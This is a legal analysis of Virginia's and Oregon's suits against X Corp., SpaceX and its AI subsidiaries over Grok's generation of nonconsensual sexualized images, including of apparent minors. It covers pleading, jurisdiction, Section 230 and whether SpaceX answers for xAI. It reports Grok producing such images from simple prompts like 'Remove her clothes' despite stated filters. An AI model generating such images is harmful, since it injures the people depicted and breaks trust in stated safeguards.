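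The states have a better argument about the period since February. They allege that Grok can still produce nonconsensual sexualized images, and by November SpaceX had owned it for more than nine months. If SpaceX's own managers decided during that time how Grok would work, what safeguards it would have or what the public would be told about them, SpaceX could be directly liable for those decisions. Liability is easier to establish under the UTPA, because SpaceX is clearly a "person". Under the VCPA, Virginia must show that SpaceX acted as a supplier in connection with the relevant transactions. SpaceX's sales of Starlink satellite internet to households would not make it responsible for a promise about a chatbot.

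SpaceX has also presented the businesses as one company. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that SpaceX posted a statement on the day of the purchase in which Musk described a combined company with rockets, satellites, X and Grok. The states can use this to argue that SpaceX bought xAI and X to run them together. However, the statement is a general description of the group and does not identify any decision SpaceX made about Grok's images.

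### Evidence that the companies worked together

Oregon takes its user figures from SpaceX's own filings, which count X and Grok as one integrated service. For the 12 months to 31 March 2026, the filings report 550 million monthly users, about one in five of whom had used Grok's AI features. This supports the claim that Grok was a substantial part of X. But SpaceX owned the two businesses for only about the last two of those 12 months. A combined figure in a report to investors is also weak evidence of which company ran the service.

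Oregon combines the companies' reports to the CyberTipline in a similar way. The 88% rise between December and January came after Grok Imagine launched on X, which fits Oregon's account of a tool and a social network making the same problem worse. The combined total does not show how much of the increase came from each company. If the roughly 135,000 reports that xAI made from 2025 onward include both months, then X Corp., which already ran a very large network and had its own reporting duties, must have made at least 200,000 of the roughly 337,000 reports in those two months.

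The companies' public statements are better evidence of cooperation. News reports credit the mid-January restrictions to different companies. Silverman cites X's Safety account, and Claims Journal cites xAI. On the day the states sued, X's safety team posted on X the same reply that a SpaceXSI spokesperson emailed to the press. If the two businesses also wrote their January assurances together, each could be liable for its own part in them. Neither news report attributes the November reply to the parent company, so it is much better evidence against SpaceXSI and X Corp. than against SpaceX.

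## The companies' case for treating them separately

The companies have not yet argued in public that the states should treat them separately, although SpaceX reportedly structured its purchase of xAI partly to shield itself from xAI's liabilities. Their only reported answer to the suits is a statement of 23 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, cited only that statement on 2 December and mentioned no reply in court. Defendants have 21 days to respond in Virginia and 30 in Oregon after receiving the complaint, so neither deadline could fall before mid-December.

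When the companies respond, they could argue that the complaints don't specify what each company did, or that courts in Virginia and Oregon have no power over some of them. They could also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. X Corp. has used a version of each argument in other litigation, but no company is yet known to have made any of them in these two cases.

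### The statement of 23 November

In the statement, SpaceXSI described its filters on prompts and images and blamed users who broke the terms of service. In the fullest text, which appears in Silverman, the company adds that sexual content involving minors, and explicit images of real people made without their consent, have "no place on X or in Grok". It says it designed Grok's protections to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies law enforcement. The statement did not directly address the lawsuits, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal.

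Blaming users is a reasonable answer to a claim that the companies made abusive images themselves, but a poor one to a claim that they misled people about safeguards. If a company promised that its filters would stop these images and they didn't, the promise was false regardless of what users did. The states can also dispute how hard users had to work. Plaintiffs in a California class action say people simply typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes", according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The statement describes the filters in the present tense, so it is little evidence of how they worked in January, and its promise about "explicit" images may not cover all the sexualized ones the states complain of.

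The companies have taken the same position in court. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the first such case, and *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that xAI was then facing suits from plaintiffs who held the company responsible. SpaceX is now suing at least two people in the United States on similar grounds. In Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato has sued over sexualized images of her, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

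None of these arguments distinguishes one company from another, and the wording of the November statement makes it harder to treat them separately. In the version that X's safety team posted, the team says "we" run the classifiers on Grok's images. When *Wired* asked about the suits, SpaceX, the parent company, directed the magazine to the same post. The states can quote this shared statement against any of the three companies that says another was responsible for Grok, although the statement does not make them a single company in law.

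### What each company did

A complaint has to state what each defendant allegedly did wrong. Attributing everything to "Defendants" instead is called *group pleading*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes an example from Virginia's complaint, which says Musk's companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM", meaning child sexual abuse material. X Corp. could reply that it released no AI product. SpaceXSI could reply that it does not run X, and SpaceX that it owned neither business when the flood of CSAM began.

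X Corp. has raised this objection before, in *Kim v. OpenAI*. Sumi Kim, a Virginia resident who apparently had no lawyer, sued OpenAI, X Corp. and seven other companies and universities in federal court in Virginia over alleged use of her work. In its October 2025 brief, X Corp. (2025) said her complaint alleged no specific misconduct by the company and so broke Rule 8, the federal rule on what a complaint must contain. It added that it did not operate Grok, "nor does it have any artificial intelligence products".

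This objection would probably help X Corp. less against the states than it did against Kim, because Kim alleged almost nothing about X Corp.'s conduct, while Virginia has identified particular statements that X made in January. SpaceX has more to gain from it, because so few of the reported allegations name SpaceX.

One of the two SpaceXSI companies, the Corp., might also benefit from separate treatment. Popular AI reports that both states sued the same four companies, a point that earlier accounts of Virginia's suit left open. The available documents mostly link Grok to SpaceXSI's LLC. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October, are a contract between Grok's users and "SpaceXAI LLC", apparently the same LLC under an intermediate name. In April, X.AI LLC had called itself the developer of Grok in a suit against Colorado, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt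 State’s AI Act* (2026). The Corp. could fairly ask what it did that the LLC did not. The states could answer that xAI described itself as both companies together when it sued a former employee in 2025.

The states also benefit from their own courts' rules. Rule 8 applies only in federal court. In Virginia's courts, a complaint is sufficient if it clearly informs the other side of the true nature of the claim. Oregon is somewhat stricter and requires a plain and concise statement of the "ultimate facts". The companies might prefer federal court. *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that Baltimore's similar suit moved there in May. Defendants commonly move a case by showing that the two sides are citizens of different states. That can work against a city, but a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose, so the companies would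 need another ground.

The states' best reply is that only the companies know how they divided the work. A lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, a writer who says Grok made sexualized images of her, offers some support. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports her lawyer's claim that Barry Murphy, an X Safety employee, gave a sworn statement supporting xAI about how St. Clair had accepted its terms. That statement is a reason to let the states see internal records before they have to assign every act to a company, though it does not establish who designed Grok's filters.

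Even a judge who agrees with the companies would usually let the states file a more detailed complaint, so the objection would mostly cause delay. But it could end the case against SpaceX if the states have no further facts about what the parent company did.

### Whether courts in Virginia and Oregon have jurisdiction

A court needs *personal jurisdiction*, which is power over the particular defendant. One of the two kinds, *general jurisdiction*, lets a court hear any claim against a company that is at home in the state. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Daimler v. Bauman*, a company has usually been at home in the state where it was formed and the state where it has its headquarters. None of the defendants appears to be at home in Virginia or Oregon.

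The states will therefore need *specific jurisdiction*, which covers only claims connected with what a company did in the state or directed at the state. In its *Kim* brief, X Corp. quoted the test that federal courts in Virginia use. A court considers whether the company deliberately did business in the state, whether the claim arises from that business, and whether it is fair to make the company defend itself there.

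| Company | Home | Relevant link to Virginia and Oregon | Likely strength of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp. | Nevada and Texas | Provides accounts and sells subscriptions to people there | Weak |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Nevada and Texas | Contracts with people there who use Grok | Weak |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Nevada; headquarters unclear | Depends on its part in building or selling Grok | Moderate |
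| SpaceX | Texas | Any decisions of its own about Grok since February | Strong, unless the states can show such decisions |

X Corp. told the court in *Kim* that it was a Nevada corporation based in Texas, and that Kim's presence in Virginia was not enough to give the court jurisdiction over it. Kim had pointed to "Virginia-originated queries" that Grok answered. X Corp. replied that it was not responsible for those answers because it operated X, not Grok, and that the queries would not establish jurisdiction even if it were.

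Virginia's case is much stronger than Kim's, because it concerns X Corp.'s own dealings with the millions of Virginians who have X accounts. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Ford v. Montana* also helps. The Court held that Ford could be sued in the states where its cars had crashed, even though it had sold those cars elsewhere, because it advertised and sold the same models in those states. X Corp. and SpaceXSI could say that they offer the same service everywhere and don't aim it at Virginia or Oregon. The federal appeals court that covers Oregon rejected a similar argument in 2025, when it let a Californian sue the payments company Shopify in California over data it had collected from his phone. Oregon's state courts don't have to follow that decision but may well find it persuasive.

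Of the three companies, SpaceX has the strongest jurisdictional argument. Its Starlink sales in Virginia and Oregon are unrelated to Grok, and a subsidiary's business in a state does not automatically count as its parent's. The argument is stronger for the January images, because SpaceX did not yet own xAI or X. The states would need evidence of SpaceX's own decisions about Grok, or a reason to attribute its subsidiaries' activities to it. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction would not clear SpaceX of wrongdoing. Virginia could sue it again in Texas, but would have to ask a Texas court to apply Virginia's consumer law.

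In suits by individuals, the companies have made a different argument about location, based on their terms of service. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, and Grok's terms name courts in Tarrant and Wichita counties. When St. Clair sued, xAI sued her in Texas and said she had to bring disputes with "xAI's affiliates" there too, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. In the California class action, xAI has asked for a transfer to Texas because three of the four plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms. In July, a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of another Grok suit to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

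That strategy is unlikely to work against Virginia or Oregon, because neither state is suing as a user who accepted the terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not bind a federal agency suing over the employee's treatment, and the same reasoning should apply here. The Texas cases may help the states a little, because a judge who has seen xAI rely on X's terms may be less receptive when X Corp. describes Grok as another company's responsibility. xAI isn't contradicting itself by relying on those terms, though, since a contract can lawfully protect a company's affiliates.

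### Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state law, so Virginia and Oregon cannot avoid it by suing under their own statutes. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the protection is limited because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as a provider of it. A company can therefore be protected for some material on its service but not the rest.

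#### X Corp. as host

X Corp.'s position is strongest when a user makes an image with some other tool and posts it on X. The user supplied the image, and whether to leave it up is a publisher's decision. Courts have applied Section 230 broadly to hosts. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia dismissed a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithms for radicalizing the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. A host may also win on other grounds. In February, X Corp. defeated a suit over intimate photos a user had shared, because the photos did not meet the wording of the revenge porn law, according to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*.

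The images that Grok's own account posted on X are a harder case, and being a separate company would help X Corp. here. If SpaceXSI made the images, X Corp. can say that they came from "another" provider, either the user or SpaceXSI. If the two were one company, X Corp. could not say this about anything Grok created. Villanueva treats X and Grok as the work of the same company, a premise X Corp. would dispute, and concludes that Section 230 fits them less well than it fits an ordinary host.

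The states could answer that X Corp. helped develop the images. According to Popular AI, Virginia alleges that X built Grok's image tools into its own service in late 2025. X Corp. denied in *Kim* that it had any AI products, but it did so about two months before those tools opened to every X user, so the denial is weak evidence of whether it had any in January.

#### SpaceXSI as maker

SpaceXSI would argue that Grok is a neutral tool, because the user chooses the photograph, types the request and decides what to do with the result. Musk made this point in a January post, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports. xAI later placed the post at the start of its complaint against the South Carolina man.

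Generating an image is different from uploading one, however. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a housing website lost its protection for discriminatory questions that it made users answer, but kept it for an open comment box. SpaceXSI could compare Grok's prompt to that box. But the comment box displayed what users had typed, while Grok supplies the harmful part of the image itself, turning a few words and an ordinary photograph into a naked body that appeared in neither. "Spicy" mode weakens the comparison further, since a website that invites illegal material is less likely to keep its protection.

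The federal appeals court covering Virginia similarly held in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022) that Section 230 did not protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly made them inaccurate. St. Clair's lawyers make this argument about Grok, calling the material it generates "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge.

xAI's suit against Colorado may hurt it here. The company challenged the state's AI law on free speech grounds, and in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* it called AI systems instruments of "free expression". It could consistently say that it has a right to design Grok as it likes and that users are responsible for particular images. But the more it presents Grok's answers as its own speech, the harder it becomes to say that they are entirely someone else's.

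Courts have not settled whether a generative model is a creator or a host. When the images appeared in January, Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote that it was far from certain that this controversy would decide the question. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thought a suit by three Tennessee teenagers might test it. Courts have tended to resolve doubtful cases in favor of immunity, according to the lawyer Louis Shaheen, whose work is summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*.

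The best-known early ruling on a chatbot gives only limited guidance. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death proceed in May 2025 against the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The judge did not decide how Section 230 applies, because the companies had relied mainly on the First Amendment. But the ruling shows that a court may, at an early stage, keep several defendants in a case about one chatbot.

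#### Promises about safety

The states' deception claims should survive Section 230 better than any claim that X merely hosted harmful pictures, because a company's statements about its safeguards are its own words, even when the images are not. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the federal appeals court covering Oregon allowed claims over an anonymous messaging app's broken promise to unmask and ban bullies, but held that Section 230 barred claims over the app's design.

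King & Spalding, the law firm that acted for TikTok, describes a case in which parents argued that platforms had taken on a duty to act by offering tools for reporting dangerous videos. The parents' claims included misrepresentation and breach of consumer protection laws, and the judge indicated at a hearing that Section 230 and the First Amendment probably barred many of them. But offering a reporting button is a much vaguer commitment than saying that a particular filter is in place. By that standard, X's 14 January announcement of new technical limits is a better basis for a claim than its "zero tolerance" policy, which a court might read as a statement of attitude.

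State suits of this kind have also gone forward, including one against Meta that a court cleared for trial in 2026, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *ICYMI* announcement. X Corp. invoked Section 230 when it challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, and the court let that claim proceed in July 2025, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). FindLaw reports that the judge disagreed with X's claim that the law would injure it by overriding Section 230. That dispute concerned users' posts, so it offers little guidance on X's statements about itself.

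Section 230 could therefore affect the two suits differently. Virginia's claims are about what the companies said and concealed. Oregon makes similar claims but also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful. That extra claim resembles the design claims that failed in *Yolo* when it is made against X Corp., but it could succeed against SpaceXSI if a court decides that Grok's images are the company's own content.

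SpaceX's protection depends on why the states say it is liable. If they hold it responsible only for what xAI or X Corp. did, it should be able to use whatever Section 230 defense that subsidiary has. If they prove that SpaceX itself made false promises about Grok, the law would probably protect it no more than it protects the other two.

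## Whether SpaceX can answer for what xAI did

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in a period that ended 25 days earlier. SpaceX could be directly liable for its own decisions about Grok since the purchase, but press accounts of the complaints do not identify any. To make SpaceX pay for the January images, the states would have to show that xAI was its agent, that SpaceX abused the separation between the companies, or that it took over xAI's debts. All three look difficult to prove on the known facts. If one of the companies behind Grok had merged into SpaceX itself, however, that company's debts would have passed to SpaceX automatically.

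### Before and after the purchase

| Date | Alleged or reported event | Timing relative to the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine with "Spicy" mode | Six months before |
| 24 December 2025 | Grok's image tools open to all X users | 40 days before |
| 29 December to 8 January | Grok makes about 3 million sexualized images | Ends 25 days before |
| 8 January 2026 | Free users of X lose the image tools | 25 days before |
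| 14 January 2026 | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people | 19 days before |
| February 2026 | Reuters reports that Grok still makes such images | About the time of the purchase, or soon after |
| 23 November 2026 | Both states allege that Grok can still make them | More than nine months after |

The exact dates for the launch and the opening to all users come from *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the class action a South Carolina woman filed on 23 January.

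Nearly all the numbers in the states' case cover the first period, including the Center's estimates and the jump in CyberTipline reports between December and January. The second period is much longer, at 294 days up to the filing of the suits, but press accounts of the complaints give no count of images for it. The states can show that Grok's safeguards still fail sometimes, but they have not yet shown publicly how often.

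The suits' main allegation about the later period is that Grok can still make sexualized images of people without their consent. According to The Record, the suits contrast this with Musk's assurances to the public and to regulators that Grok can no longer do so. Many of the images of apparent children that the Center found remained available at separate web addresses after X removed the posts. If any were still there in February, X Corp. was hosting them under SpaceX's ownership.

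The dates of the tests therefore matter more than they would in a case against xAI alone. Reuters published its results in February, and any tests its reporters ran in late January would show how Grok behaved under its previous owners. Press accounts don't give dates for the tests Virginia's investigators ran. Jones took office only in mid-January, so they probably did most of their testing after the purchase.

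An old promise can also lead to a new violation. Someone who subscribed to Grok in June, relying on a safety policy written the year before, entered a new consumer transaction. If the policy was false, SpaceXSI or X Corp. could be liable for leaving it in place. SpaceX would not be liable merely because it owned both companies by then.

### SpaceX's own decisions

The leading American case on a parent company's own liability is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A chemical plant in Michigan had polluted the ground, and the federal government wanted the plant's former parent company to help pay for the cleanup. The Supreme Court held that the government could make the parent liable either by piercing the subsidiary's corporate veil or by showing that the parent had itself run the plant's operations that dealt with pollution. Running the subsidiary in a general way was not enough.

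The Court accepted that parent companies normally watch a subsidiary's results, approve its budget and set broad policy, and that the same people often manage both companies. Courts presume that a shared executive who makes a decision about the subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary. The presumption weakens as the executive's conduct departs from normal corporate practice, and it is weakest when a decision plainly harms the subsidiary and benefits the parent. A parent is also directly liable if someone who works only for the parent takes charge of the activity in question. In *Bestfoods*, an employee who worked only for the parent had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs, and the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

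*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, so it does not bind a Virginia or Oregon court applying a consumer statute. But the Court relied on ordinary principles of company law, and state courts are likely to find its reasoning persuasive.

Under that case, the states suing over Grok would have to show that SpaceX's own people decided how the image tools worked, what safeguards they had or what consumers heard about them. It would be good evidence if a SpaceX engineer approved a weak filter, or if a SpaceX executive with no job at SpaceXSI insisted on keeping "Spicy" mode. Showing that SpaceX budgeted for more computing power would not be enough, even if SpaceXSI used some of it to make images.

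Musk's position is harder to classify. Baltimore describes him as chief executive of both SpaceX and X.AI Corp. at all relevant times. Virginia alleges that he led the decision to compete on sexual content, and that he and his colleagues saw "a market opportunity for more profits", as The Record quotes the complaint. That decision seems to date from 2025, when SpaceX was at most a small investor in xAI, so Musk probably made it for xAI. Since February he could have been acting for either company, but a decision that makes Grok more popular benefits SpaceXSI as well as its parent, so the *Bestfoods* presumption would normally still apply.

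Musk's assurances that Grok had stopped making the images may be more useful to the states. Any assurance he gave on SpaceX's behalf after February, such as in a letter to a regulator, would be SpaceX's own statement. The states would then have to connect it to consumers, since a false statement to a regulator is not automatically a deceptive trade practice. The Record does not report when Musk gave the assurances or in what capacity.

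Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer (not the Sumi Kim who sued X Corp. in Virginia), describes the company's leadership differently. In *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a suit over his dismissal in September 2025, he alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba resisted safety measures and ignored Musk's instructions to follow the law and test the models properly. Kim also says he complained in December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, that the company was putting too few resources into safety. These allegations are hard to reconcile with Virginia's account of Musk's role. The conflict matters less than it seems for the case against SpaceX, because both accounts concern people who ran xAI before SpaceX owned it.

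The states can establish what SpaceX knew more easily than what it did. Musk knew about the January images, and courts generally treat a chief executive's knowledge as the company's when it relates to his work there. SpaceX also told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action. But an owner who knows that a subsidiary is breaking the law usually has no duty to consumers to stop it, so the states would need to identify a decision by SpaceX or a statement that it should have corrected.

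The companies' reply to the suits helps SpaceX a little. In the text Silverman quotes, SpaceXSI said "we keep testing and adjusting" Grok's protections as abusers change tactics. If that is accurate, the people making these decisions in November worked for the subsidiary. But a spokesperson's "we" is weak evidence of who employed them, and SpaceX told investors in May that it was still reorganizing its AI business. If the reorganization moved Grok's safety staff onto SpaceX's own payroll, their later decisions would be SpaceX's decisions. Employment records would quickly show who employed them, and the states can ask for those records if the case against SpaceX lasts long enough.

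### xAI as SpaceX's agent

An agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is liable for what the agent does within the scope of that work. A subsidiary can be its parent's agent for a particular task even if the two are otherwise properly separate. Agency is less drastic than veil piercing because the court does not have to find that the subsidiary was a sham.

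The states would need to show that SpaceX had the right to control the specific work that caused the harm. In *Murphy v. Holiday Inns* (1975), a woman who slipped at a motel sued the company whose brand it used. The franchise contract required the motel to follow a long list of standards, but the Virginia Supreme Court found no agency relationship because Holiday Inns did not control the motel's daily operation. In *Vaughn v. First Transit* (2009), a negligence case, the Oregon Supreme Court similarly looked for a connection between the right to control an agent and the conduct behind the claim.

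SpaceX can replace the managers of its AI business, but every sole owner has that kind of power. If that power were enough to make a subsidiary its owner's agent, every wholly owned subsidiary would be one, and limited liability would protect owners very little. The states would have a stronger case with a services agreement under which SpaceXSI runs Grok for SpaceX, or with instructions from SpaceX about image filters, but neither has become public.

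One small piece of evidence does concern public statements. SpaceX answered *Wired* by pointing to the X safety team's post, so the states could say that SpaceX let its subsidiary speak for it. That would help with any claim about the November statement, but it falls far short of showing that SpaceX directed the promises users read in January.

Agency is a particularly weak basis for holding SpaceX responsible for what xAI did in January, when SpaceX was only a small investor in xAI and had no right to direct its engineers. SpaceX also could not easily have become responsible later by ratifying xAI's conduct, which means adopting it after the fact. Buying a company does not in itself ratify everything it did. A principal can ratify an act only if the person who acted was acting, or claimed to be acting, for that principal, and nothing suggests that xAI was running Grok on SpaceX's behalf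 in January.

### Piercing the veil

Veil piercing would make SpaceX liable for its subsidiaries' debts even if it made no decisions about Grok, but courts require much more than control of a subsidiary before they allow it. The tests in Virginia, Oregon and Nevada are worded differently but have a lot in common.

| Law | What the states would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Virginia: *Beale v. Kappa Alpha Order* (1951) and *Dana v. 313 Freemason* (2003) | SpaceX dominated the subsidiary so fully that the two were not really separate, and used that control to commit a fraud or other injustice, evade an obligation or gain an unfair advantage |
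| Oregon: *Amfac Foods v. International Systems & Controls* (1982) | SpaceX actually controlled the subsidiary, behaved improperly in using that control, and so left the state unable to get an adequate remedy from the subsidiary |
| Nevada: section 78.747 of the Revised Statutes | SpaceX governed the subsidiary, the two were inseparable in interest and ownership, and treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote manifest injustice |

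Virginia and Oregon courts may not use their own tests. The Grok companies and X Corp. were formed in Nevada, and American courts commonly apply the law of the state where a company was formed when deciding whether its owners must pay its debts. Virginia has a statute to this effect for LLCs from other states. The states could argue that local law should apply because their own consumer statutes were violated, but the fact that local law defines the violation does not mean it also determines who pays. Nevada law seems more likely to apply in Virginia, and Oregon courts could go either way.

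The choice of law probably would not change the result, since all three tests require some abuse as well as control. But it could change who decides, because Nevada's statute assigns the question to the judge and Oregon has asked for a jury. An Oregon court might still treat that part of the Nevada rule as procedural and follow its own practice.

The states have some evidence that SpaceX and its subsidiary are closely tied. SpaceX owns the whole business, has guaranteed leases for it and has put its own name on it. Oregon's courts can consider whether an owner presented itself and its company to the public as one enterprise, and the name "SpaceX Super Intelligence" helps that argument. But corporate groups normally share a brand. The lease guarantees can support either side, because a landlord would not need SpaceX's guarantee if SpaceX already owed the subsidiary's debts.

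The states lack evidence of abuse. Reuters' sources described protection from xAI's liabilities as one aim of the February structure, but that is a lawful reason to own a business through a subsidiary. Corporate lawyer Gary Simon called protecting shareholders from liability "a key reason" for buying a company this way, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI*. A court that treated this aim as improper would put many ordinary acquisitions at risk.

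The argument for holding SpaceX liable would be stronger if SpaceX took cash or valuable assets out of SpaceXSI and left it unable to pay a judgment. Oregon in particular could then say that SpaceX's conduct had deprived the state of a remedy. Virginia's law may be less favorable to this argument. In *Perpetual Real Estate Services v. Michaelson Properties* (1992), a federal appeals court applying Virginia law overturned a verdict against an owner whose company had paid out its profits and could not meet a debt. The court concluded that the owner had not used the company to disguise a wrong.

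At the time of the purchase, though, xAI was short of money and had little to take. Since then SpaceX has more likely put money into the business than taken it out, so the states would find it hard to argue that SpaceX drained the subsidiary. They could instead argue that SpaceX gave SpaceXSI too little capital for the risks it was running. To prove this, they would need SpaceXSI's own accounts, because the group's published accounts don't report it separately.

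SpaceX cannot have abused its ownership of xAI when the January images were made, because it did not yet own the company. The states could still pierce the veil if SpaceX later abused its control to keep xAI from paying for what happened in January, but no such conduct has become public.

Several companies also separate SpaceX from the network. The February merger agreement put X.AI Holdings LLC directly below SpaceX. City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) describes X Corp. as a subsidiary of X.AI Corp., and Stanciuc says that SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. now houses X. If both are right, the states would have to trace a claim against X Corp. through at least two companies to reach SpaceX, unless they could show that SpaceX dominated X Corp. directly.

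### Taking over xAI's debts

Successor liability usually concerns a company that buys another's business without buying the company itself. The buyer generally does not take the seller's debts. Courts make exceptions if:

- the buyer agreed to take them, openly or by its conduct;
- the sale was really a merger;
- the buyer is the seller continuing under another name;
- the sale was a fraud on people to whom the seller owed money.

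The Virginia Supreme Court applied this rule in *Harris v. T.I., Inc.* (1992) and declined to add a broader exception for buyers who keep making the same product. Oregon's courts recognize similar exceptions.

SpaceX's purchase does not fit the rule very well. The companies that built Grok kept their own assets and debts after the February mergers, so SpaceX did not need to succeed them. SpaceX also did not take on legal claims against them in the merger agreement.

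Devin Kim's complaint, by contrast, alleges that SpaceX "owns and operates xAI and has taken on its assets and liabilities". This may be a loose description of the purchase, or Kim's lawyers may know of a later transfer. The published agreement does not support the claim that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities in February. Virginia and Oregon also could not simply cite the allegation as proof, because an allegation in one case is not evidence in another.

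If SpaceX moved Grok's software, staff and contracts from the subsidiaries into the parent after February, the exceptions would become relevant. The owner, the product and probably the managers would all be the same, which is close to the usual case of a business continuing under another name. The states would still have to address the old companies' survival, since the continuation exception normally applies when the seller is left as an empty shell.

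If X.AI Corp. had merged into SpaceX itself in September, a valid claim against X.AI Corp. over an image from January would now be a claim against SpaceX. The rule that passed the old holding company's debts to X.AI Holdings LLC would also apply to SpaceX, because Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has the same rule as Nevada. The states would not have to prove that SpaceX knew about the image, controlled Grok or abused anything.

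The liabilities SpaceX inherited would depend on which company had merged into it. If X.AI Holdings LLC merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would inherit the holding company's liabilities but not those of the Grok developers. If X Corp. merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would inherit claims about X's promises and its hosting of images, but not claims about Grok's design.

SpaceX could have done this without much publicity, since a parent can usually absorb a wholly owned subsidiary without a shareholder vote. It would have had to file the merger with the state, so the Nevada and Texas business registries should show whether it happened. The available signs, including Oregon's list of defendants, suggest it didn't. X.AI LLC has also kept litigating under its own name since the purchase, including in its Texas suit against Ashley St. Clair, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should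 Go On* shows.

### How other Grok suits have treated SpaceX

The January class action named only X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. Its lawyers filed it ten days before the purchase, so the absence of SpaceX is little evidence of whether they thought it was liable. They alleged that the employees mainly responsible for Grok, including its image tools and its integration with X, were xAI staff in California. That helps SpaceX, a Texas company, because it attributes the relevant decisions in January to xAI. The lawyers also alleged that xAI sold access to Grok through X's subscriptions, starting at $8 a month, and described the two weeks of free image tools as a kind of free trial.

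Baltimore sued on 24 March, seven weeks after the purchase, and included X Corp. and SpaceX as defendants. Its complaint is the closest public model for the states' suits, and it shows how little a plaintiff could then say about the parent company. The paragraph introducing SpaceX says that Musk founded the company, has been its chief executive and has had substantial influence over its strategy and products. It also gives the date the companies announced the purchase, but it does not describe anything SpaceX did with Grok.

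Baltimore alleges that X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp. acted "jointly and in concert" in offering and promoting Grok, but leaves SpaceX out of that allegation. Its explanation of why a Maryland court has power over the defendants includes one paragraph on the xAI companies and another on X Corp., but covers SpaceX only in general paragraphs about "Defendants". The city says the companies' policies were still in force on 30 January, three days before the purchase. Its evidence that Grok was still producing the images afterwards consists largely of news reports from mid-January.

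SpaceX appears once in Baltimore's account of the images. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Baltimore treats the bikini post as an endorsement of Grok's editing tools by the owner and public face of xAI and X. It does not say that Musk was speaking for SpaceX, and a picture of the company's rocket is poor evidence that SpaceX approved the post.

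Baltimore is seeking civil penalties, restitution, the companies' profits and an order to change their conduct. Stempel reported for Reuters that the order would require xAI to change Grok's design. SpaceX could fairly argue that the court could issue such an order without the parent company as a defendant, though Baltimore could answer that the order should also bind a parent able to reorganize the business.

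Private plaintiffs still focus largely on the developer. In a class action that expanded in July, a Wyoming woman says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the suit also accuses SpaceXAI of failing to adequately report suspected child exploitation. The duty to report falls on the company that provides the service, so it would be an awkward basis for suing that company's owner.

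None of the rulings reported so far in the deepfake cases addresses whether SpaceX is a proper defendant. A California federal judge let a group of women suing xAI keep their names private because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A judge there also refused to pause the women's proposed class action or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. That case appears to be the one that began in January. The July ruling in New York was about moving a Grok suit to Texas.

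The court hearing Baltimore's lawsuit could be the first to rule on whether SpaceX can be held responsible for what xAI did, since that suit names SpaceX and is older than the states' suits. It is unclear whether SpaceX has asked to be dismissed from the case. A decision in SpaceX's favor would not bind Virginia or Oregon, which could point to about eight more months of SpaceX owning xAI than Baltimore could when it filed.

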